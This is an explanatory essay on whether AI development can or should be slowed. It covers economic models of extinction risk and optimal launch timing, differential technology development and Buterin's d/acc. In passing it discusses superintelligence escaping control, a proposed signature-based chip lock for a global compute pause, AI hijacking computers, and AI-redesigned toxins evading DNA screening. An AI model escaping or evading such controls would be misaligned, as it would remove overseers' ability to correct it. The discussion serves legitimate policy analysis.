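Models spread much more easily than chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that models with openly published weights trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. So a rule for a few leading companies would soon have to cover everyone who could copy or modify an open model. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, a system that took 100,000 chips to train today would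 take about 1,600 in four years. Control over chips could therefore hold back the most capable models for some years, but it would become steadily less effective at keeping developers from reaching any fixed level of capability.

AI also has few substitutes. Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation will outcompete one possible substitute, AI tools that help workers without replacing them. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, while a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. This is convincing when companies are free to choose the cheapest option, but rules can keep people in their jobs. Computers do most of the flying on an airliner, but regulators still require two pilots, and because the rule applies to every airline, none can undercut the others by flying with one. Rules like this would be harder to keep if other countries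 dropped them and grew much faster as a result.

AI differs from cloning most in its military and commercial value. Developers already earn billions of dollars from systems well short of the ones that worry people most. Maas wrote in Verfassungsblog in 2022 that a technology is easier to abandon if it needs a long and uncertain effort before it makes any money, if it belongs to a single institution, or if the public dislikes it. He found these features weak or absent in AI, and profits have since made the first weaker still.

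Partly restricting AI might also achieve less than partly restricting nuclear power. A country that builds half as many nuclear power stations produces roughly half as much waste. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, a ban that stopped nine developers out of ten would fail. AI Impacts gives this as a reason for pessimism even if the world regulated AI as strictly as it has nuclear power.

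Nuclear weapons are the closest of these precedents to AI, because they are also powerful and hard to replace. Their history suggests that governments can limit the spread of a dangerous technology for decades if they control a scarce ingredient, but it gives no reason to expect the leading powers to forgo the technology themselves.

### Counting technologies that never arrived

The physicist Edward Teller planned a nuclear weapon with a yield about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States never built it, and few people have heard of it. Maas argues in the Verfassungsblog article that people underestimate how common such restraint is because abandoned technologies leave little or no record. Maas has since assembled about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need investigation.

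The list is also biased in the other direction. It includes hovertrains and nuclear-powered aircraft, and governments gave up the aircraft partly because they were expensive. Giving up a technology that wasn't worth its cost is weak evidence that people can resist one that is. Maas replies that historians can make the opposite mistake of assuming that any project a government cancelled was unworkable.

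Even a perfect list of abandoned technologies would not show how often restraint succeeds, because that also depends on how many attempts failed. Restraint would be the normal result if the 160 cases came from 200 serious attempts, and a rare exception if they came from 20,000, but nobody knows the total. The founders of Mechanize have the same problem with their examples of failed restraint. They cite Britain's ban on exporting machinery and the American campaign against strong encryption in the 1990s, but they don't say how they chose them. The evidence therefore shows that restraint sometimes works, but not how likely it is to work for AI.

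### Whether, when, in what form and for whom

The determinists' strongest claim is usually that a useful technology will arrive sooner or later. Much of what people care about depends on other questions, such as when it arrives, what form it takes and who controls it.

Timing can change who benefits or survives, as it did for the Aztecs. It also matters because people can get better at making collective choices. The AI researcher Kulveit, replying to the Mechanize essay on LessWrong, accepts that humanity is not very coordinated today but thinks it is becoming more so. States had no permanent body for negotiating with one another in 1900, but by 1987 they could agree to phase out an industrial chemical. If coordination keeps improving, a delay may hold until people can make a lasting decision. The trend could also reverse, as it did in the 1930s, and competition over AI might contribute to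 that.

The form of a technology often depends on who was selling it. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* says that household refrigerators run on electric motors rather than gas because of the power industry's influence over consumers. Electric cars are a more doubtful example. In the Verfassungsblog article, Maas says they lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol engines were more masculine. But batteries were also heavy and gave a short range. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that people often exaggerate how easily technology could have developed differently. Still, competition between states had little influence on the design of refrigerators, and it would probably leave many features of AI undetermined too, such as whether a chatbot flatters its users.

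Believing that something is inevitable can also make it more likely, like the hype that interested Land, and it discourages opponents, who see resistance as futile. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) examined 14 texts by leading figures in AI and found that promises of a wonderful future often came with claims that progress was inevitable. The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement for people who want to "accelerate the inevitable". In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, takes the essay's message to be that people who can't beat the automators might as well join them. The commercial interest of Mechanize's founders is a reason to check their examples, though it doesn't make them wrong.

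Someone can accept nearly all of their determinism and still reject their enthusiasm. The blog post *Water Above the Ocean* defends a form of technological determinism and treats it as a reason for concern. Today governments need their citizens' labour, because workers produce the wealth that states tax. If machines did all the work, citizens would have to rely on the kindness of their rulers, or on whatever power they still had without jobs. On this view, the more certain full automation is, the sooner people need to settle who will own the machines and how everyone else will keep a say in their use.

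## When is faster progress worth a risk of catastrophe?

Even if governments can delay a technology, accelerationists think the delay usually does more harm than good. About 62 million people die each year, mostly from disease and ageing. If faster progress brings a cure one year sooner, it saves everyone the disease would have killed in that year. Andreessen says that deaths are a form of murder if AI could have prevented them but was blocked.

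The lives lost to delay have to be weighed against the risk of extinction. Suppose AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, so that a year's delay would mean 31 million more deaths. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million deaths on average. The delay would therefore save more lives than it loses if it cut the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

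This comparison leaves out how many years each person loses, the value of greater wealth, and everyone not yet born. Several economists and philosophers have built models that include these factors.

### Counting everyone who might ever live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a civilization that had settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of about 10¹³ stars and their galaxies that includes our own. If each star supported 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. If the civilization ran human minds on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

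Someone who wants there to be as many happy lives as possible might conclude that nothing matters more than speed. Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more, because an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) would lose all of those lives and not just a few years' worth. Suppose the settled civilization would last T years. A delay of D years loses D years of its existence, while cutting existential risk by Δ gains Δ × T years on average. The delay is worthwhile if

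D < Δ × T

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years and Δ is one percentage point, D can be as long as 10 million years, roughly the figure in the paper. By the same formula, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion.

The result depends on counting a life that might exist in a billion years as equal to one that exists now. People who reject that assumption point out that it makes the interests of everyone alive today count for almost nothing. The result also depends on the delay reducing the risk, and nobody can tell whether a real policy changes the risk by one in a billion, or whether it raises or lowers it. The argument is more useful for comparing large changes in risk, such as a fall from 10 per cent to 5 per cent.

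### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones leaves out distant generations and asks how much extinction risk people should accept to get richer. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), using AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Society can stop using AI at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk.

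Another year of AI raises consumption by a share g and puts everyone's life at risk with probability δ. Society should stop when

v(c) = g/δ

Here c is consumption per person, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. With Jones's figures, g/δ is 10. He puts v at about 6 in the United States today, because a life valued at $10 million with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, about six times what an average person consumes.

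v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar. How fast v rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Years of AI use before stopping | Consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
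|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

So people with γ of 1 would accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, while people with γ of 2 would stop before their consumption had doubled. Economists commonly use values in this range, so answering the question with this model requires better evidence on γ. But if the annual risk were 2 per cent, g/δ would be 5, which is below 6, so society shouldn't use AI at all, whatever γ is.

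When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would raise welfare by only a sixth, so it would not justify a one-off extinction risk above one in seven.

Jones also considers AI that reduces deaths from other causes, and he finds that people should then accept much more risk. A person who already has five televisions gets little from a sixth but may value another healthy decade as much as the last. His simple model doesn't allow for the annual risk to fall as researchers learn to make AI safer.

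### Getting through a dangerous period quickly

Jones assumes that society is safe once it stops. But it might stop at a dangerous level of technology, for example when laboratories can design new viruses but can't yet make vaccines quickly enough.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the economist Philip Trammell analyse this problem in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In their basic model, each level of technology has its own annual risk of catastrophe. The chance of surviving the whole period is

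S = e^(−H)

where H is the sum of the annual risks. Suppose that at the normal pace a society would spend 50 years at dangerous levels of technology, with a risk of 0.5 per cent a year. H is then 0.25, and the total risk is 22 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, the society spends only 25 years in danger and the total risk falls to 12 per cent. If it stops halfway and stays there, catastrophe is almost certain in the end.

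Aschenbrenner and Trammell add that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety, for the same reason that v rises in Jones's model. The annual risk may therefore rise while new technologies create new dangers, then fall as people spend more on controlling them. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Faster growth brings the safer period forward, even if it raises the risk in the next few years.

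This is the best economic argument for acceleration, because it appeals to safety itself. But it assumes that going faster doesn't make each year much more dangerous. The table shows the total risk in the 50-year example if it does:

| Speed | Annual risk | Years in danger | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5% | 50 | 22% |
| Double | 0.5% | 25 | 12% |
| Double | 1% | 25 | 22% |
| Double | 2% | 25 | 39% |

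Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that acceleration can increase total risk if it adds enough danger directly or if policy is bad enough. Both conditions are plausible for AI. Companies in a race have less time to test each system, and legislators and safety researchers may not be able to speed up as much as the technology does.

A superintelligence might also create most of its risk at the moment people launch it, however long they took to get there. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this transition risk, to distinguish it from the risk of remaining in a dangerous state. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) combines the two. While people wait, they face a background risk of some other catastrophe, h, each year. When they launch, they face a one-off risk, p. If safety research reduces p at a steady rate r, they should launch when

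p/(1 − p) = h/r

Suppose the launch risk is now 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, people should wait 29 years, until the launch risk is just under 1 per cent. If the background risk is 1 per cent a year, they should wait only eight years and accept a launch risk of nearly 9 per cent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that it would be rational for selfish people to gamble even more.

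### Learning before a technology spreads

Slow adoption can also be best when nobody expects extinction. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider a technology that raises productivity in many industries but might lead to a disaster through misuse. Society doesn't know at first whether the technology is dangerous, but learns more over time. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one.

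In a simplified version of their model, an industry should adopt the technology when

b > λ × μ × D

where b is the benefit per year, μ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the chance of a disaster each year if it is, and D is the damage the industry can't undo. Suppose b is $1 billion, μ is 50 per cent, λ is 10 per cent and D is $30 billion. The expected damage is $1.5 billion a year, so the industry should wait. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. After seven such years μ is down to a third, and adoption becomes worthwhile. An industry with $60 billion at stake should wait 16 years. The best policy is therefore to start where mistakes are cheap and spread the technology gradually.

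Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth can justify slower adoption if the damage is large and increases with the technology's power. Suppose the damage in the example starts at $1.2 billion a year and continues for ever, and that both damage and benefit grow with the technology. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the damage has a present value of $30 billion if the technology improves by 1 per cent a year and $60 billion if it improves by 3 per cent. The faster improvement lengthens the wait from seven years to 16.

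These results hold only if the damage is irreversible and the evidence arrives while adoption is still limited. If industries could easily switch back, D would be small and they could start at once. If people could discover the dangers only by using the technology everywhere, they would learn nothing by waiting. Companies that don't pay for the damage will adopt too early in either case. A single tax on the technology helps but usually isn't enough, because the damage differs between industries.

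### What is best for people alive today?

The strongest case for hurrying comes from counting only people alive today. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age while waiting. He works this out in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the more common analogy to Russian roulette, in which a player who declines is safe.

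His first model has two options, launching a superintelligence now or never launching one. Without it, people now alive have an average of about 40 years left, which is global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 per cent, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If L0 is life expectancy without superintelligence, L1 is life expectancy after a successful launch, and p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, the two options are equal when

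(1 − p) × L1 = L0

With L1 at 1,400 and L0 at 40, p is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. Launching would lengthen the average life at any risk below that.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. The break-even risk would be 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, and 2.4 per cent if it added one year. Discounting the future also lowers the break-even risk. If people discount each future year by 3 per cent, the 1,400 years are worth less than twice as much as the 40, and the break-even risk falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent.

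### How long should existing people wait?

A break-even risk of 97 per cent does not mean people should launch at 96, because they could wait for a safer system. In Bostrom's second model the launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r. Everyone has an annual risk of death of m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, where m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. Life expectancy is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

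p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The wait is ln(p₀/p*)/r years. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every year, so that r is 0.693. Then p* is 3.4 per cent, and the risk takes 2.6 years to fall to that level. Launching at once would give people an average of 1,120 more years. Waiting raises the average to about 1,270, even though some people die before the launch.

This table from the paper shows how the best wait depends on the starting risk and the speed of safety research:

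| Fall in risk each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense when safety improves at a moderate pace, because people gain little by waiting if it improves very slowly and don't need to wait long if it improves very fast.

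But the model greatly exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. At an annual risk of death of 1/40, about 205 million people would die in the first year, while the paper's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million, or 0.76 per cent of the population. The model's figure is higher because it applies the same risk at every age, whereas most people now alive will die decades from now. Putting 0.76 per cent into the formula lengthens the wait from 2.6 years to 4.3 if the risk of catastrophe halves each year. If that risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait goes from eight months to 11 years, or about ten after allowing for the ageing of the population.

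For the same reason, people of different ages should disagree about when to launch. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so on life expectancy alone he gains almost nothing from a launch this year, while a woman with a year to live might reasonably accept a large risk. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

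In his later models, the speed of safety research varies. He expects it to be fastest just after a superintelligence is ready to launch, when researchers can test the real system. In one scenario, the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year for the five years it takes to build the system. It then falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for a few months and 25 per cent for another year, and more slowly after that. The best policy is to pause for about four months before launch. If society could also choose how fast to build the system, it should build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

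That plan depends on developers pausing when it is hardest to do so, just after they have raced to build the most valuable machine in history and while rivals may be only a few months behind. If they launched without pausing, they would have lost five years of safety research by hurrying, without getting the faster progress that the pause was supposed to provide.

Bostrom worries more about pauses that go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects, and a government strong enough to enforce a ban might become tyrannical. Chips could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively afterwards. A temporary ban might also become permanent. Some of these are failures of enforcement, but anyone deciding whether to attempt a pause still has to take them into account. If a pause is equally likely to cut the risk from 20 per cent to 10 or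 raise it to 30, it does not reduce the risk on average.

### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and considers the paper accelerationist. At 58, he is one of the existing people it is meant to benefit, but he thinks the race to superintelligence might kill him before he is 65.

Most of the detailed criticism is in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where Kulveit objected that besides long and pleasant lives, real people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. He expected readers to forget the paper's assumptions and remember only that a famous philosopher favoured speed. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the paper's moral view as a whole, but considers it one part of a more complicated view and thinks its implications are worth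 working out.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Suppose medieval Europeans had been offered a potion with a 5 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone. They had perhaps 30 years left on average, and 5 per cent of 1,400 is 70, so under the formula they should have drunk it, even though there would then almost certainly be no Europeans today.

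Bostrom replied that governments care much more about living citizens than about distant generations, and often leave their debts for those generations to pay. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. He is right that this makes a large difference to the result. Another commenter recalculated the case in which the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. The wait rose from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

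Some evidence suggests that many people would not make even this sacrifice. A supporter of acceleration cited a study by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and his colleagues, in which most participants, when asked without further explanation, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. But more did when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences.

A user called cousin_it objected that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death. The people who control a superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Even if they were not cruel, they might keep its benefits for themselves. If only the world's approximately 3,000 billionaires got the 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 40.0005, and the break-even risk would be about one in 80,000.

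Several commenters asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom does consider better medicine, and says it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years. But he doesn't estimate how likely this is, so his main results apply to a world where ordinary medical research makes little difference to how long people live. If less dangerous AI systems could speed up that research, people could have some of the benefits without launching superintelligence.

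### Where the disagreement lies

The models make different assumptions about whose lives count, how large the risk is, and how quickly it falls while people wait. The next table starts with a risk of 20 per cent and shows how long it is best to wait under different moral views. The last column uses Binder's condition, with a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year.

| Fall in risk each year | Existing people, Bostrom's death rate | Existing people, actual death rate | Everyone who might ever live |
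|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 79 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 7 years |

The moral disagreement matters most when safety improves slowly. It would matter much less if the starting risk were 1 per cent, since none of the people in the table would then wait more than three years. But estimates of the risk from superintelligence range from under 1 per cent to over 90 per cent, and people on the two sides usually assume different risks.

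Nobody has measured how fast the risk falls, either. The rate would depend on what people did with the time. The risk might fall a lot if the best researchers spent a year testing existing systems, but it might rise if rival companies secretly built larger ones during that year.

None of these models supports going as fast as possible whatever the risk. In Jones's example, people should not use AI at all if the annual risk is 2 per cent, and Aschenbrenner and Trammell make an exception for acceleration that is dangerous in itself. Even in Bostrom's timing model, it is best never to launch if the risk is 99 per cent and isn't falling. The supporter of acceleration in the LessWrong discussion conceded that "my case for acceleration depends in large part on the risk being low".

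## Can protective technologies be sped up and dangerous ones held back?

Most of these models treat technological progress as having a single speed. But a government could speed up work on vaccines while slowing down experiments that make viruses more contagious.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called this approach differential technological development. He doubted that anyone could completely ban a commercially valuable technology in a world of many independent states, and noted that with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. He thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive. In biotechnology, for instance, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and he wanted biological weapons delayed as long as possible.

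Someone can agree with the founders of Mechanize that every useful technology will arrive eventually and still want to change the order in which they arrive. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, sees no strong reason why people had to cross the oceans before they invented vaccines. If vaccines had come first, and the sailors had shared them, the peoples of the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that followed the sailors' arrival.

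Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, proposed delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it:

| Kind of technology | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Makes a disaster more likely or more harmful | Methods of making a virus more contagious |
| Safety | Changes a risky technology to make it less dangerous | Code locks on nuclear weapons |
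| Defensive | Protects people without changing the risky technology | Vaccines |
| Substitute | Gives the same benefit with less risk | Solar panels in place of coal |

Inventing a safety technology isn't enough if people won't use it. Sandberg notes that the American military resented the locks on its nuclear weapons, and may have kept the codes set to all zeros for years.

Solar power is his example of successful acceleration. The price of panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled, so after ten doublings they cost about 11 per cent of the original price. The first buyers paid far more than later ones, and fewer would have bought panels without subsidies and concern about pollution.

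A powerful enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most bank transfers and private messages. Nobody has built one yet, but mathematicians have designed replacements for that encryption, and the American standards agency published the first three in August 2024. Suppose a hospital has to keep its records secret for 15 years and needs five years to switch to the new encryption. Spies can copy the encrypted records now and decrypt them later, so some records could leak if a suitable quantum computer arrives within 20 years. Switching a year sooner helps the hospital as much as delaying the quantum computer by a year, and the hospital can do it without anyone else's agreement.

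### Defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin's version, d/acc, adds a political aim. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he agrees with Andreessen that technology has done far more good than harm and that people lose a lot when it is delayed. But he doesn't think the pursuit of profit automatically leads to the technologies people need. He points out that governments had to agree to protect the ozone layer, and that solar panels became cheap because people who worried about the climate worked on them and paid for research.

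Vitalik Buterin thinks the two aims of d/acc, defence and decentralization, support each other. Where attack is easy, people are more likely to accept a strong ruler who promises to protect them. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to invade, which helped it leave a lot of power with its cantons. But mountains are not enough, since Afghanistan is also hard to conquer and has rarely had a liberal government.

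He divides defence into four domains:

- Physical defence includes infrastructure that survives a disaster or a war. The satellite internet service Starlink, for example, helped to keep Ukraine online after the Russian invasion.
- Biological defence includes air filters, cheap virus tests, and vaccines that local laboratories can make from published instructions.
- Cyber defence includes zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove one fact without revealing others. A woman could prove that she is a citizen without giving her name.
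- Information defence includes Community Notes on the social network X, which attaches a correction to a post if users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

His two aims can conflict even in these examples. Starlink belongs to one company, and in 2022 its owner, Elon Musk, refused a Ukrainian request to switch it on near Crimea.

Biological defence provides the strongest argument for d/acc. Suppose that each person with a new airborne disease infects three others. If air filters halve transmission, each infects 1.5. If enough people also wear masks or stay at home to cut the remaining transmission by 40 per cent, each infects 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. Filters work on viruses that nobody has identified yet, are no use to an attacker, and don't require government coercion. But against a disease as contagious as measles, where one case can lead to 15, the same measures would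 still leave each person infecting 4.5 others.

### If there are only a few years

Buterin found the criticism from AI safety researchers most convincing. They said that his plan might work if superintelligence were 50 years away, but that it might be only six years away, and then people would also have to slow down the dangerous technology. He responded with two proposals in *d/acc* (2025).

The first is to make people pay for damage that AI does. Buterin would start with users, because they decide how to use a system. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold liable the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. More unusually, he suggests liability for anyone whose equipment an AI takes over during an attack. If an AI hijacked 10,000 computers to do $1 billion of damage, and the owners shared the cost equally, each would owe $100,000. An owner who cut the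 yearly chance of a hijacking from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would save $900 a year on average, so protection that did this for less would be worth buying.

This liability would push thousands of organizations to improve their defences without a regulator telling them how. But it would put a heavy burden on a hospital with old computers, and as with other kinds of liability, nobody can collect more than the owners have. Buterin admits that it wouldn't restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

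The second proposal, for use only if liability is too weak, would make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Each industrial AI chip would contain a lock that needed three signatures every week to keep the chip running, one from each of three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies couldn't shut down the chips in one country and spare those in another, or secretly exempt an army. Laptops and other consumer devices would have no lock.

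Preparing such a pause would take years. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year and every new chip has a lock, chips without locks will still make up more than 10 per cent of the total for over three years, and more than 1 per cent for nearly seven. Governments would therefore have to require the locks well before they were sure they needed them.

The effect of the pause would also fade. If better methods kept halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, developers left with a tenth of their computing power could do as much after two years as 80 per cent of it would have allowed at the start. Progress in methods would probably slow, because researchers need computers for their experiments, but Buterin agrees that the pause is only a stopgap. He expects that whatever needs a supercomputer now will run on a laptop in about five years.

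He thinks even a short pause would be worthwhile, because a year of work in "wartime mode" can achieve as much as a hundred complacent ones. That is probably too optimistic. The first Covid vaccines took less than a year, while a new vaccine commonly takes about ten. Researchers had also already spent years working on related viruses and the new vaccine technology.

### Buterin and Verdon

Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, co-founder of e/acc, in March 2026. According to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), the main question was whether anyone can steer acceleration. They also discussed open-source AI, the concentration of power, and whether slowing AI down is realistic or desirable. Their other statements show that they agree on a lot.

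Verdon and Buterin are closest in their views on concentrated power. Verdon fears a world government with a single AI. Buterin fears that AI could let a board of five people rule a country, because they would no longer need thousands of officials to watch everyone or soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Both therefore have reasons to want many people to own powerful AI. Verdon's argument for variety supports open models over a few closed ones, and his company is trying to make AI hardware use less energy, which could make it cheaper for people to run AI themselves. Buterin wants open-source software, vaccines and medical devices.

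But Buterin doesn't think having many AIs would be enough. He draws a comparison with Ethereum, whose developers don't want any one program to run too much of the network. The most popular program's share fell from over 70 per cent to under 45 per cent, but only because people deliberately worked to reduce it. A superintelligent AI that could improve itself might pull far ahead of its rivals, and no human effort could then restore the balance.

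They also disagree about steering and delaying technology. Verdon thinks physics favours growth and that limits on risk would stop disruptive inventions too. Buterin sees several possible futures, including traps that people could never leave. He thinks people can choose among these futures, so a delay is useful if they spend it building defences. Verdon's objection is weak if a trap is permanent, because losing control for ever would be much worse than going without some inventions for two years.

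### Does defence keep up?

The main objection to d/acc is that the same tools often help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds flaws in software helps companies fix them and thieves exploit them. Buterin replies that people also argue about whether taxes reduce freedom, but they don't give up on freedom. This is a fair answer if the doubtful cases are marginal, but general-purpose AI is one of those cases, and it is the technology that people most want to steer. Sandberg thinks differential development is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are varied and unpredictable.

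Even experts misjudge more specialized inventions. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers then used it to design stealth aircraft. Sandberg replies that some dangers are obvious in advance. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.

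If AI helped attackers and defenders equally, one might expect the balance between them to stay the same. But in 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that it can shift first towards attack and then towards defence as both sides improve. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds a share p of them, independently of the other. Attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss, so they have

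100 × p × (1 − p)

The table also shows what happens if only four-fifths of computers get the repairs:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every computer gets the repairs | Average per computer if four-fifths do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 |

Better AI eventually protects everyone who installs security updates, but the period before that is more dangerous than the present. People who don't install the updates remain in danger. Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack exploited that flaw and disrupted hospitals across England that had not yet updated their computers.

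Results from 2025 suggest that AI can do a lot for defenders. In August DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $150 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers hadn't known about. The competition didn't measure how quickly thousands of organizations would install the repairs. But in November Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations, a few of which they broke into.

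Biology has a similar problem. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft and other organizations reported that AI could redesign toxins so that the software often missed them. They warned the software's makers before publishing, and the improved versions caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work as toxins. The study was done on computers, so it doesn't show how many of the designs would have been harmful.

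Even if the software catches 97 per cent of dangerous designs, an attacker who ordered ten different ones would have a 26 per cent chance of getting at least one past it, if the chances were independent. But the software would almost certainly catch some of the others, so a company that investigated every alarm could stop the whole order. The attacker could avoid this by ordering each design from a different supplier, unless the suppliers shared their alarms.

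Proponents of differential development can learn from both cases to let defenders use new tools first. If a developer gives the makers of important software access to a new model a few months before its release, they can fix many flaws in their software before attackers find them. This works only while the developer controls the model and rivals don't have one as good.

The most important protective technology for AI may be a reliable way to give it the goals its developers intend. Sandberg considers this a clear case for differential development, because he thinks powerful AI would probably be disastrous if it arrived before such a method existed. But research on controlling AI can also make it more profitable. Safety researchers helped develop the training of language models on people's ratings of their answers, which made chatbots much easier to sell.

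The past successes Buterin cites are also less reassuring for superintelligence. He writes that one version of a technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes, and gives smog and the ozone layer as examples. In both cases people had years to see the damage and respond, but they might not get a second attempt if a superintelligence escaped control.

### Who chooses?

Someone has to decide which technologies count as protective and pay for them. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, sympathizes with d/acc but says Buterin leaves open how to change markets to favour good technologies. For example, a school that buys air filters also protects its pupils' families and neighbours, but the neighbours don't help pay, so schools will buy too few.

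Buterin's answer is to fund such projects without a central planner. One method that he helped to develop, quadratic funding, rewards a project for having many supporters. If donors give amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

A project with 100 donors who give $1 each receives $10,000, while a project with one donor who gives $100 receives only $100. A sponsor pays what the donations don't cover, and usually scales all the grants down to fit a budget. This lets a large group choose what to fund, but Buterin admits the method quickly becomes a popularity contest. Software that other programs rely on may get nothing because few people have heard of it.

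He has since proposed deep funding, in which jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models then estimate all the other comparisons, and the final result gives most weight to the models that agree best with the jurors. This should help obscure projects, though somebody still has to choose the jurors and the goal.

Sandberg argues that having many funders is an advantage. If 20 funders each have a 10 per cent chance of recognizing a good project, the chance that at least one supports it is 88 per cent. But the same arithmetic applies to dangerous projects. If 20 laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that an experiment is safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64 per cent. Decentralization therefore works better for speeding technologies up than for holding them back.

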